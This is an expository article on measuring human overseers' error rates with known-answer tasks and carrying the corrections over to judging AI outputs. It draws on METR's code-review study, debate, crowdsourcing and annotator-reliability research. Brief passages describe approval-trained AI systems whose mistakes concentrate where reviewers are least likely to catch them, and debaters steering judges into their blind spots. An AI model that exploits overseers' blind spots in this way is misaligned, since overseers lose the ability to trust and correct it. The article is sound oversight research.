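# Calibrating human overseers on tasks with known answers before trusting their judgments elsewhere

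## Measuring an overseer's errors and carrying them over

An overseer, or judge, is a person whose verdict on an AI system's output is used to train or select the system, or to approve the output. Some overseers say which of two answers they prefer, and developers train language models on those preferences. Others rate competing systems so that a company can choose between them, or read code that an AI agent wrote and decide whether it may go into a product.

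Overseers sometimes accept flawed work and reject sound work. Counting these errors requires the right answers, which nobody has for much of the work that people most want from AI. One remedy, common in other fields, is to give overseers some tasks with known answers, count their errors, and use the counts to decide how much to trust each overseer's judgments on other tasks. This relies on the assumption, which is hard to test, that overseers will err in the same way on both sets of tasks.

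Maintainers of open-source software projects decide which proposed changes to accept. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, hired four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. Most of these changes had already passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers accepted 68% of those 47. METR attributed the shortfall to noise in the reviewers' judgments and divided every AI score by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

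The 47 human-written changes were known-answer tasks, which are tasks whose correct answer the organiser knows and the judge does not. Crowdsourcing platforms call them gold questions, and researchers who collect estimates from experts call them seed or calibration questions. The AI-written changes were the target tasks, on which somebody wants a judgment but has no correct answer to check it against. Dividing by 0.68 was a carry-over, the use of an error rate from known-answer tasks as an estimate for target tasks. It used the maintainers' false-rejection rate of 32%. A false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that a judge rejects, and a false-approval rate is the share of flawed outputs that a judge accepts.

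"Calibrate" has two meanings in this field. Psychologists and forecasters mean confidence calibration, the match between a person's stated confidence and the share of their answers that prove right. A well-calibrated person who says "80% sure" is right about 80 times in 100. Calibrating an overseer means measuring that person's errors and allowing for them, the way one allows for a clock that runs five minutes fast. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Someone who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question, when the right answer is yes half the time, has perfect confidence calibration but gives no information about which answer is right. A very overconfident reviewer who consistently passes one in five flawed outputs has poor confidence calibration, but the reviewer's errors are easy to allow for.

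### Where the proposal comes from

In AI, the idea grew out of work on scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that people could not reliably judge unaided. In one such method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a judge who could not have found the answer can still tell which side is being honest.

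That hope depends on the judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier. With a strong judge, an honest debater can point out biases and gaps, and the judge corrects for them; with a weak one, the winning move is to play on the biases. They guessed that there is a threshold of ability, above which debate favours the truth and below which it favours whatever persuades, and they did not know on which side of it people fall. (They also allowed that the threshold could differ so much from question to question that even good judges would fall short on many.)

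Irving and Askell hoped that experiments could find, train or assemble "superjudges", much as a forecasting research project had identified "superforecasters", amateurs whose predictions of world events stayed unusually accurate for years. But debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, so nobody can score the judge's answers. Irving and Askell therefore proposed to begin in simple, verifiable domains, where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, and to work up from there.

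This all depends on whether judge ability generalises across domains, which is one of seven questions they listed for social scientists to answer. They argued that if the ability does not carry over from one checkable domain to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to the novel arguments of a very capable AI. They had some grounds for optimism, because although expertise often fails to transfer, the ability to weigh an argument differs from knowledge of a subject and might transfer even when knowledge does not.

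The comparison between debate judges and forecasters is loose because forecasters can keep being scored on the kind of question that matters. Tournament organisers can check each forecast once the outcome is known, but a debate judge working on questions without known answers gets no more scores after the initial test. Irving and Askell call transfer between checkable domains necessary for trusting debate, but it is not sufficient, because it doesn't show that a judge's accuracy carries over to questions that can't be checked.

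*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, nevertheless builds on their paper. Its research questions include whether giving less weight to raters with poorly calibrated confidence would improve the training signal.

### The correction formula

Suppose a judge approves a share a of a large batch of outputs, and the true share of correct outputs is p. Let r be the judge's false-rejection rate and f the false-approval rate. The approved pile holds the correct outputs that the judge did not refuse, plus the flawed ones that slipped through:

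a = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (a − f) / (1 − r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, where p is the share of people with a disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models that grade other models' answers. Most recent work on the formula concerns such AI judges, but the algebra is the same for a human judge.

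Suppose a judge refuses 10% of correct outputs and accepts 20% of flawed ones on known-answer tasks, and approves 62% of the target outputs. If the same error rates hold on the target outputs, the share of them that are correct is p = (0.62 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. Out of 100 target outputs, the judge approves 54 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 flawed ones, so an approved output is correct 54 times in 62, or 87% of the time. The raw approval rate of 62% is close to the true 60% here only because the 8 flawed outputs approved nearly offset the 6 correct outputs refused.

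Suppose errors are harder to spot in the target outputs than in the test items, so the judge's real false-approval rate on the target outputs is higher than 20%. The table keeps the approval rate at 62% and the false-rejection rate at 10%.

| False-approval rate on the target task | Outputs truly correct | Approved outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (as on the test) | 60% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 44% |
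| 0.62 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, every output is flawed and the judge approves 62% of them. The approval rate is 62% in all three situations, so someone who sees only that rate cannot tell them apart.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derived the size of the mistake exactly. Write r* and f* for the judge's real error rates on the target. In the notation used here, the corrected estimate is then too high by

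[p(r − r*) + (1 − p)(f* − f)] / (1 − r − f)

In the table's middle row, this comes to 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.30, the gap between the reported 60% and the true 30%. The organiser will underestimate the quality of the outputs if the judge rejects more correct work on the target than on the test, and overestimate it if the judge accepts more flawed work. Overestimating is the more dangerous mistake for safety. The denominator is Youden's J, a standard measure of test quality that runs from 1 for a perfect judge to 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The smaller J is, the more any mismatch in error rates between test and target distorts the estimate.

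METR's division by 0.68 is this formula with r = 0.32 and f = 0, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. METR had a little evidence about this, because the maintainers also reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the automated tests. They approved a failing change for only one of the 27 bug reports involved. METR treated that as an error in the tests, but it could equally have been the maintainers' error. Setting f to 0.04 only lowers the example score from 50% to 47%. But a change that fails its tests is probably easier to fault than one that passes them and is subtly wrong, so f may be higher for changes that pass. If f were 0.20, the same 34% acceptance rate would mean that 29% of the changes were good. The false-rejection rate is also uncertain, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. The 68% is based on only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of roughly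 13 points either way, which could put the adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%.

More known-answer tasks would shrink such margins. A hundred flawed test items are enough to estimate a false-approval rate of 0.20 to within about 8 points, which puts p between 55% and 64% in the worked example. Adding more test items would not help with the drop from 60% to 30%, because they are the wrong kind of item.

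Lee and colleagues prove that the formula still works when the share of correct outputs differs between test and target, as long as r and f stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of correct items in the calibration set from 30% to 70% while about 51% of the target items were correct. The formula's average error stayed under 0.7 points. The paper's own method was more precise when the shares matched, but its estimates went from 14 points too low to 14 points too high as the calibration share varied. The 87%, however, does depend on the share of correct outputs. If only 20 in every 100 outputs are correct, the same judge with the same error rates approves 18 correct ones and 16 flawed ones, so an approval is right barely more than half the time.

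Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, avoid the difficulty with a stronger assumption, that the items with known answers are a random draw from the same pool as the rest. The error rates then match by construction. Ameur and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, in which experts check a random sample of the target items. In their simulations, auditing 12% of the items kept the average error at about 2 points, while corrections built from separately collected labels were off by 8 to 19 points. This is good advice wherever experts can check target items, even if it takes effort. Where nobody can, no such sample is available, and the known-answer tasks must come from a different population than the target, if only because somebody was able to answer them.

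Ameur and colleagues show how to report a success rate honestly when the known-answer test covers only part of the target. In one of their examples, the test items provide no information about 20% of the target, so the data can only place the success rate between 44.5% and 64.5%, a range as wide as the uncovered share. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from the easy, short items to the rest gave 43.1%, which is outside the range. By the same logic, the range for a target that the test does not cover at all is 0 to 100%, unless there is a reason from outside the test to think that the errors carry over.

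### Shared, personal and domain-specific error

Whether a judge's errors carry over depends on where they come from. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* describes a standard model in which a score is the sum of the item's value, the rater's bias, and random noise. In this model, a strict proofreader is equally strict on every item.

The Google model leaves out two parts of a judge's error that matter for carry-over. Shared bias is the error that most judges make in the same direction. The judge-by-domain part is specific to one judge in one domain, such as a reviewer's leniency about statistics or harshness about prose. The model does include the rater's own bias, called personal bias here, which is a judge's lasting departure from the other judges across domains. A judge's departure from the truth in a given domain is the sum of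 these three parts, plus the noise of single verdicts, which averages out over many items.

Suppose, for illustration, that personal leniency varies between judges with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and that the part specific to each judge in each domain has a standard deviation of 8. The variances are 36 and 64. Measurements of the same judges in two domains share only the personal part, so the correlation between them is 36 / (36 + 64) = 0.36. If a judge was 10 points more lenient than average in the first domain, the best prediction is that they will be 3.6 points more lenient than average in the second. The standard deviation around that prediction is about 9 points, so there is roughly one chance in three that the judge will be stricter than average there.

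Noise in the test weakens the prediction further. If the 10-point figure came from 50 flawed items, it is uncertain by nearly 6 points, and the predicted leniency falls to about 2.7 points. Spreading the test over several domains helps more than lengthening it in one. A judge who averages 10 points too lenient across four domains has a predicted leniency of 6.9 points in a fifth. The spread around that prediction narrows only slightly, to a little under 9 points, because testing in other domains cannot reveal what is specific to this judge in the fifth.

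That calculation does not measure shared bias. If every judge accepted 30 percentage points more of the flawed work in the new domain, the correlation would still be 0.36 and the judges would agree with one another as closely as before. The Google post describes a similar case in which people labelled advertisements for policy violations. One group of labellers agreed with each other more closely than the experts agreed with each other, yet flagged too many advertisements. A second group, which used newer tools, agreed less among themselves but came closer to the experts' verdicts. Only a comparison with outside answers revealed the first group's bias.

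Pooling judges does not reliably correct their errors. Irving and Askell point out that majority votes strengthen both weakly good and weakly bad judgments. If five independent judges are each right 40% of the time on some class of question, their majority is right 32% of the time. Statisticians can estimate three judges' error rates without known answers, from the pattern of their agreements, but the method requires the judges' errors to be independent once the truth is fixed, and shared bias violates that condition. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of public data in which AI judges' errors were strongly correlated, including those of two judges built on the same underlying model.

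### Selecting, weighting and correcting

An organiser can do three things with a judge's test score, and they ask for different amounts of stability.

Selecting judges means keeping those who scored best on the test items. This only requires that the judges rank in the same order on the target items. Suppose three judges accept 10%, 20% and 30% of flawed test items, and 40%, 50% and 60% of flawed target items. All three do much worse on the target items, but the first judge is still the right one to pick.

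Correcting a judge's approval rate with the formula requires the error rates measured on the test to be the same on the target task. Suppose half of the target outputs are correct, and the best of those three judges refuses 10% of the correct ones and approves 40% of the incorrect ones. That judge approves 65% of the batch. Correcting with the 10% false-approval rate from the test gives an estimate of 69% correct, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 65%.

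Weighting, which gives better judges more say in a joint verdict, falls between the two because it uses the size of the gaps between judges. When judges are independent and face a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for each judge is the logarithm of their odds of being right. A judge who is right 90% of the time then counts about 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70% of the time. If both lose 20 points on the target task, the weaker judge is guessing and should get no weight. The old weights are then wrong even though the judges' order hasn't changed, but they are still better than weights that favor the weaker judge.

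Irving and Askell similarly argued that a finding that one debate format is truth-seeking with 90% confidence may not hold for more advanced systems, while a finding that it beats another format is more likely to. The same reasoning favours selecting good judges over correcting for judges' errors. They also imagined an operation with thousands of people, in which the better judges would get more weight or a supervisory role. But ranking judges does not show whether the best one is good enough. If debate works only above some threshold of ability, deciding whether to rely on it requires an absolute measure of the judges' ability.

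Academic peer review has long tried to correct for harsh or lenient reviewers, with mostly discouraging results. According to Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, simple corrections such as adding a constant to a harsh reviewer's scores often work poorly, because people's scales differ in more complicated ways. They quote the programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful". Many researchers conclude that a reviewer's scores are useful only for ranking the papers that reviewer scored.

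Wang and Shah proved that this goes too far. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Each reviewer's scale may be distorted in any way, as long as that reviewer would give the better paper a higher score. Rankings can do no better than a coin toss here, because each reviewer sees only one paper. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores, and it does better than a coin toss whatever the distortions. It works because the gap tends to be larger when the better paper has the higher score. Suppose one reviewer would give the worse and better papers 1 and 5, and the other would give them 6 and 8. If the first reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 1 and 8, and the better paper leads by seven. If the first reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 5 and 6, and the worse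 paper leads by one. So scores keep some information even when nobody has corrected their level. But the advantage can be tiny, and the proof requires each reviewer to score better work higher. A judge who prefers a polished wrong answer to a clumsy right one violates that condition, which is the main concern on target tasks.

### How a target task can differ from the test

A judge's error rates can change with the subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark two language models' answers to exam questions in mathematics and biology. For one judge, Mistral Large, Youden's J was 0.40 on the first model's mathematics answers but 0.09 on its biology answers, little better than chance. On the second model's answers, it fell from 0.52 to 0.38. Fiedler then used one set of error rates to correct both models' scores, as an organiser might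 do to save effort. In biology, the first model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the second. Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put the first model 12.7 points behind, and the corrected ones put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from the true difference. People may be more or less consistent than these AI judges, but the example shows that a carried-over correction can do more harm than no correction.

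Difficulty can change too, and for the tasks that matter here it nearly always will, because known-answer tasks are ones that someone could solve. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges grading agents that carry out tasks on websites. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the runs, but between 18% and 48% on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues caution that length may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, an error rate averaged over mostly short runs would have been badly wrong for an agent whose runs are long.

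The formula is supposed to work even when the share of flawed items differs between the test and the real job, but it does so only if the judge's error rates don't change with that share. This is plausible for a program that grades each item separately, but doubtful for people. UK AISI's research agenda describes human auditors watching a stream of AI actions that are nearly all fine, and notes how hard it is to stay attentive when the task is to catch rare failures. A test in which half the items are flawed is convenient for measuring f quickly, but it may keep a judge more alert than the real job will.

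Judges may also know, or guess, that they are being tested. METR's maintainers knew that their decisions were hypothetical, and they earned a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. METR also notes that they may have recognised some of the human-written changes as ones their project had already accepted, which would have raised the 68% and made the adjusted AI scores too low. More often, a test probably overstates a judge's usual accuracy, because someone who suspects that an item is a plant reads it more carefully than a routine item.

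Finally, the target outputs may come from a system that has learned to win approval. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), such training leaves mistakes concentrated among those "that human reviewers are least likely to catch". Mistakes in test items written by people, or by a system without this training, have not been selected for being hard to catch.

For debate, UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that skilled debaters steer them towards. A judge might be wrong on only 2% of the ordinary questions, but if the debaters learn to end half of their debates inside that 2%, the judge is wrong at least half the time. A reader of the post asked how anyone could verify a bound on human error when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply offered two partial solutions.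 Larger and more expert teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers can raise the amount of error the protocol guards against until useful work begins to suffer, then lower it a little. The reply conceded that this second option "isn't amazing", and it sets the allowance by its effect on useful work, without measuring the judges' errors.

Any case of carry-over can be described by what the organisers measured and on which known-answer tasks, where they applied the result, and whether anyone could check that it held there. METR measured how often maintainers accepted 47 human-written changes that their projects had once merged. It then applied the result to changes written by AI agents for the same three projects, a small step by the proposal's standards. Nobody could check that the result held for those changes, because the maintainers' verdict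 was itself the standard.

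## Crowd workers tested with hidden gold questions

Crowdsourcing platforms pay large numbers of strangers a few cents at a time for small judgments, such as whether a photograph contains a certain bird or whether a web page fits a search query. The buyer usually knows nothing about the workers, and some of them click at random to get paid faster, so buyers hide gold questions, whose answers they already know, among the ordinary ones. Crowdsourcing is also a good place to test whether corrections based on gold questions carry over to other questions, because researchers can run the procedure on items whose answers they already have, withhold some of those answers, and check how well the corrections work on the withheld items.

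*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes one such arrangement, which CrowdFlower ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers judged whether products from an online shop's search engine matched the query, earning 20 cents for every 25 results. They first had to get through 20 training results, and then saw five gold questions for every 20 ordinary ones. A worker who got a gold question wrong saw the right answer and the reason for it. If a worker's accuracy fell too low, the system warned them and then shut them out.

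CrowdFlower scored workers by the percentage of gold questions they answered correctly, which can be misleading. About 83% of the ordinary results in this job were "Not Matching", so a worker who always gave that answer without looking would have been right on 83% of them. The real workers averaged between 69% and 79%.

### Confusion matrices

A better record is a confusion matrix, which separates errors by true answer. It has a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the worker can give, and each cell holds the rate at which the worker gives that column's answer when the row's answer is true. For approve-or-reject questions, it contains the same information as the false-rejection and false-approval rates. With gold questions, you can estimate each cell by counting. If a worker saw 50 matching results and called 10 of them "no match", the estimate for that cell is 20%.

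Suppose three workers judge search results, half of which really match.

| Worker | Says "match" when it matches | Says "match" when it doesn't | Overall accuracy | "Match" answers that are right | "No match" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 67.5% | 61% | 89% |
| Swaps the labels | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Random | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The worker who swaps the labels has the lowest accuracy, but a buyer who knows about the swap can reverse every answer and get 90% of them right. The lenient worker is also useful, because a "no match" from this worker is strong evidence, even though a "match" is weak evidence. If five equally lenient workers, whose errors are independent, split four to one in favour of "match", a majority vote accepts the result, but the chance of a real match, calculated from their matrices, is only 44%.

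The random worker says "match" 60% of the time whatever the result, so their answers can't be corrected. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) calls a rater "spammy" if they say yes at the same rate for true and false items. Youden's J is zero for such a rater, and the correction formula from the previous section would divide by zero.

Real workers have consistent biases. *Correcting for worker biases* describes people labelling the tone of tweets, some of whom tended to call positive and negative tweets neutral. Le and colleagues cite an experiment on rating films in which weighting workers by their error rates on gold questions raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8%.

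### Estimating error rates without gold

Gold questions take a lot of work to create, because somebody has to establish the answers first. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without gold questions. They were working with patient records, where observers disagree and nobody has the true answer.

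Their method works in rounds. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional truth, and score every worker against it to get provisional confusion matrices. Then go back to the questions and use the matrices to work out how probable each possible answer is:

probability that the truth is t ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

Here π(t) is how common answer t is overall, and C₁(t, y₁) is the rate at which the first worker answers y₁ when the truth is t. The method then rescores the workers against these probabilities and repeats the process until the numbers converge.

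Multiplying the rates relies on the independence condition that shared bias violates. If most workers share a mistake, the method counts the dissenters' right answers as errors and lowers their influence. Han and colleagues point out a related problem. The model typically has two solutions, one where the workers are mostly right and one where the true answers are reversed and the workers are mostly wrong. They exclude the second by assuming that every rater does better than chance, which is usually reasonable but can't be confirmed from the votes alone.

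The method often gains little even on ordinary labelling work. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) observes that buyers usually collect five or more labels per item from workers they have already screened. Across the data sets it compared, methods based on confusion matrices had lower average accuracy than a plain majority vote.

### Error rates that change with the items

Le and colleagues found that a worker's confusion matrix depends partly on the gold questions, although both ways of estimating it treat it as a fixed property of the worker. They split 255 workers into five groups with the same job, instructions and pay, and varied the share of "Not Matching" answers in the training questions from 8% to 84%. All the groups then judged results of which 83% were "Not Matching". Workers trained on the 8% mix recognised 70% of the non-matching results, while those trained on the 84% mix recognised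 83%.

Workers had evidently learned from the training which answer to expect. Le and colleagues recommend a roughly even mix of answers in training, because the group trained that way produced the most accurate majority votes, at 87.7%, against 85% for the group whose training resembled the real job. The groups were small (17 to 37 workers in each passed the training), so the exact ranking may not replicate. But the shift in workers' answers supports the earlier concern that a false-approval rate measured on a test full of flawed items may not apply when flaws are rare.

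Workers' accuracy can also vary among items with the same true answer. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, tested for this in seven public data sets of yes-or-no tasks. They first confirmed that a single accuracy figure per worker is not enough. On photographs that might show a certain bird, the median worker's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between photographs with the bird and those without it. When they shuffled the true answers at random 999 times, the largest median gap was 18 points. They then rejected Dawid and Skene's assumption that a worker is equally accurate on all items with the same true answer in 10 of 14 groups of items, though they doubt that all of these differences matter in practice. They also found that exceptionally reliable "expert" workers did not play a significant role in these data, which is a little discouraging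 for anyone hoping to find such workers by testing a crowd.

The largest test of item-dependent errors uses data from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify photographs of galaxies. *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz, 2015) uses 2.5 million of the project's answers, in which 46,000 volunteers classified 91,000 objects as smooth galaxies, disks or image artifacts. The majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference answer on 23% of the objects.

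Most of these errors were in the same direction. For a wide range of galaxy sizes, the majority called too few galaxies smooth, and experts had traced the volunteers' bias to size and two other measurable features. More votes don't correct this bias, because the photograph causes most viewers to make the same error, and majority voting makes that error more likely. If a certain kind of smooth galaxy looks like a disk to 60% of people, a majority vote of 21 people will be wrong about 83% of the time.

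A fixed confusion matrix doesn't help much either, because it averages over misleading and straightforward galaxies. Kamar and colleagues let the matrix vary with the galaxy. Their model used weighted sums of 52 features, which software had extracted from each image, to predict how often people would give each answer. They fitted the weights by comparing votes with reference answers on half of the galaxies, then tested the model on the other half. Their best version also estimated each volunteer's error rates, and gave those estimates more weight for volunteers who had classified more galaxies. This mattered because most volunteers had classified very few. In samples of 1,000 galaxies, the average volunteer gave about 3.5 answers, far too few to estimate a separate matrix for each person.

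In one run on 1,000 galaxies, majority voting was right 76% of the time and this model was right 94% of the time. The model corrected three quarters of the majority's mistakes and made one new one. With some reference answers to learn from, the models that used features were also significantly more accurate than the fixed-matrix models, including Dawid and Skene's. Several of the fixed-matrix models became less accurate as the number of votes per galaxy rose above three, presumably because they gave more weight to a mistake when more voters shared it.

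This is the strongest evidence so far that organisers can correct a bias that most judges share, but it required reference answers, and the features that caused the errors had to be among the 52. The reference answers relied on a correction that experts had written by hand, so part of what the model learned may have been that correction. Kamar and colleagues also assigned galaxies at random to the training and testing halves, so the known-answer tasks were a fair sample of the target tasks. They did not test the method on galaxies unlike any in the training half.

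### What item difficulty adds

Another family of models gives each item a difficulty. These come from educational testing, where the usual formula is

chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination a is how sharply the item separates more able people from less able ones, and c is the chance of answering correctly by guessing. Han and colleagues added these item effects to Dawid and Skene's model and tried 18 variants on about 4,000 dental X-rays. The same five dentists had checked each X-ray for early decay. Dawid and Skene's model predicted more split votes than the dentists produced and failed the statistical check. Only three variants passed, and all three included difficulty. On a second data set, in which Mechanical Turk workers had judged sentence pairs, no variant reproduced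 the pattern of votes.

Easy gold questions hide differences in ability that matter on harder target items. With a = 1 and c = 0, two workers with abilities 4 and 2 answer gold questions of difficulty −1 correctly 99% and 95% of the time. Twenty such questions would barely separate them, since the weaker worker has a 38% chance of a perfect score. On target items of difficulty 3, however, they are right 73% and 27% of the time.

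To use the formula to predict accuracy on hard items from answers to easy ones, an organiser needs to know how difficult the hard items are. Without known answers, the only evidence of difficulty is how much the raters disagree. An item that nearly everybody gets wrong in the same way produces little disagreement, so it will usually look easy. Kamar and colleagues add that difficulty predicts whether a worker will make a mistake but not which mistake, so it can't correct a bias like the one towards disks.

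### From one task to another

So far the known answers and the target answers have belonged to the same task. Nguyen, Wallace and Lease (2016), in *A Correlated Worker Model for Grouped, Imbalanced and Multitask Data*, tested whether workers' answers to one question about Galaxy Zoo photographs could help estimate their error rates on another. In one test, the first question was whether a galaxy was smooth or a disk, and the second was whether a disk was edge-on. In the other, the first was whether a galaxy had a central bar, and the second was whether it had spiral arms. They compared three estimates of each worker's error rates on the second question. The first used only answers to that question. The second merged the answers to both questions, as if a worker's error rates were the same on both. The third let the error rates differ but estimated how strongly they were correlated.

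Merging gave much larger errors than using the second question alone, even though all the questions were about the shape of galaxies. This was partly because of a shift that most workers shared. The averages Nguyen and colleagues reported imply that a typical worker wrongly said yes about 19% of the time on the first question and about 7% on the edge-on question.

Modelling the correlation helped when there were few answers to the second question, though the gain was sometimes modest and disappeared as more answers were added. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the workers' scores without giving a correlation coefficient. They describe the relationship as positive overall, but with a "surprisingly large number" of workers who did better on one question and worse on the other. They suspect that people interpreted the questions differently.

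In their simulations, borrowing gave no visible improvement at the weakest setting, where the correlation between workers' rates of recognising true cases on the two tasks works out at about 0.36. The improvement grew as the correlation rose towards 0.9. The previous section's illustration of personal leniency also had a correlation of about 0.36.

In another of their experiments, volunteers screened medical abstracts for clinical trials. Fewer than 5% of the abstracts were relevant, so most volunteers had seen too few relevant ones for anyone to measure how often they missed them. Only 156 of the 576 had labelled at least five relevant and five irrelevant abstracts. Most of the improvement came from knowing whether a volunteer was a novice or an expert and falling back on the average for that group. Anyone measuring how often overseers miss rare flaws would have the same shortage of data,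 and an overseer's training or profession may then be a better guide than a short personal record.

### Golden questions for AI feedback

Some crowd workers are paid to compare chatbot answers. Two people can reasonably prefer different answers, so it is hard to tell an unusual opinion from a careless choice. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed the problem as a contract in which a worker gets base pay plus a bonus for passing a check on golden questions.

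In this model, more golden questions make the check more precise, so a worker can save effort by doing just enough to pass. The uncertainty about who passes therefore shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/√(n log n) for n questions. If effort were fixed, it would shrink exponentially. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for choosing gold questions. The answers should be highly certain, because when thoughtful people split evenly on a question, their answers can't be told apart from guesses. The questions should also have the same format as ordinary ones and come from the same distribution, so that workers behave the same way on both. To find such questions at scale, they used a reward model, a program trained on human preferences to predict which answer people will prefer, and picked the comparisons where its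 predictions were most certain.

They tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. The bonus for getting both right was worth half the base payment. The golden questions looked ordinary to 45 people, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with an instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

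| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven, for people who got both right | For people who got at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking golden questions identify good annotators better. The direction of the effect is plausible, but with 45 people in each version and seven scored questions per person, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between the gaps. A two-question test is also imprecise, since someone who guesses on both passes a quarter of the time and a worker who is right 90% of the time fails almost one time in five.

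The other seven questions were also fairly clear. Liu and colleagues needed correct answers to score them against, so they kept only comparisons where a reward model gave more than a 90% chance to the answer that earlier annotators had preferred. For the golden questions, the figure was above 99.99%. The experiment therefore measured carry-over from extremely clear questions to fairly clear ones.

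The two criteria conflict, because the most certain comparisons in a data set are not a representative sample of it and are probably easier than the rest. Some of the uncertain questions that get removed have no right answer, like one of Liu and colleagues' examples, in which two chatbots give similar tips for attending a seminar. Others have a right answer that most people can't see, such as whether a long proof contains a subtle mistake, and an overseer's errors matter most on these questions.

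A reward model used to pick the questions may also reproduce human biases, because it is trained on human choices. If people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model may give the wrong one a much higher score. Workers who share the bias would then earn the bonus, and a worker who saw through it would lose it. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the candidate questions afterwards, which would help where the experts can recognize the right answer.

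I think the sensible reading is that golden questions of this kind test effort.

 

Liu and colleagues' model uses a single quantity for how committed a worker is, and someone who clicks carelessly on easy questions probably clicks carelessly on hard ones too. But a careful worker may still be unable to judge hard questions, and testing that requires including hard ones. When Kamar and colleagues had a limited budget for expert answers, they requested them for the galaxies their model was least certain about, and its accuracy improved faster than with galaxies chosen at random.

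### Corrections for annotators and across tasks in 2026

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to language model training. Without using gold questions, they estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator, with categories for preferring the first answer, preferring the second, and a tie. An annotator's reliability is their average accuracy across the three categories. Comparisons on which reliable annotators agree get more weight in training, and an even split gets half the maximum weight. They report that the resulting models perform better than those trained with standard methods.

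"Right" here means agreeing with an answer that the method inferred from the annotators' own judgments. If most annotators prefer polished but wrong answers, the method will give those annotators high reliability scores and give their unanimous errors the most weight. Huang and colleagues' model also has no term for the difficulty of the comparisons each person received, although they argue that the scores account for it.

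Correcting a shared bias requires an outside comparison. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) deals with annotators who check computer-proposed labels for objects in images and tend to confirm them. Comparing their answers with unbiased ones gives the size of this tendency, δ. The correction subtracts δ from the share of votes for the proposed label and divides the result by 1 − δ. If 70% of annotators accept a label and δ is 0.4, the corrected figure is about (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 50%. This is essentially the correction formula with no false rejections. An overseer who approves an AI system's suggested verdicts may have the same tendency, but measuring it requires unbiased judgments on similar items.

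In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) worked out how far corrections can be shared between tasks. They corrected an AI judge's scores, not people's, but the statistical problem is the same. The judge compared two chatbot answers to the same election question, where the user had mentioned a different race or political party in each case, and rated how similar the answers were in meaning. Each of the 72 comparisons covered 186 questions, and human raters also scored 40 of them.

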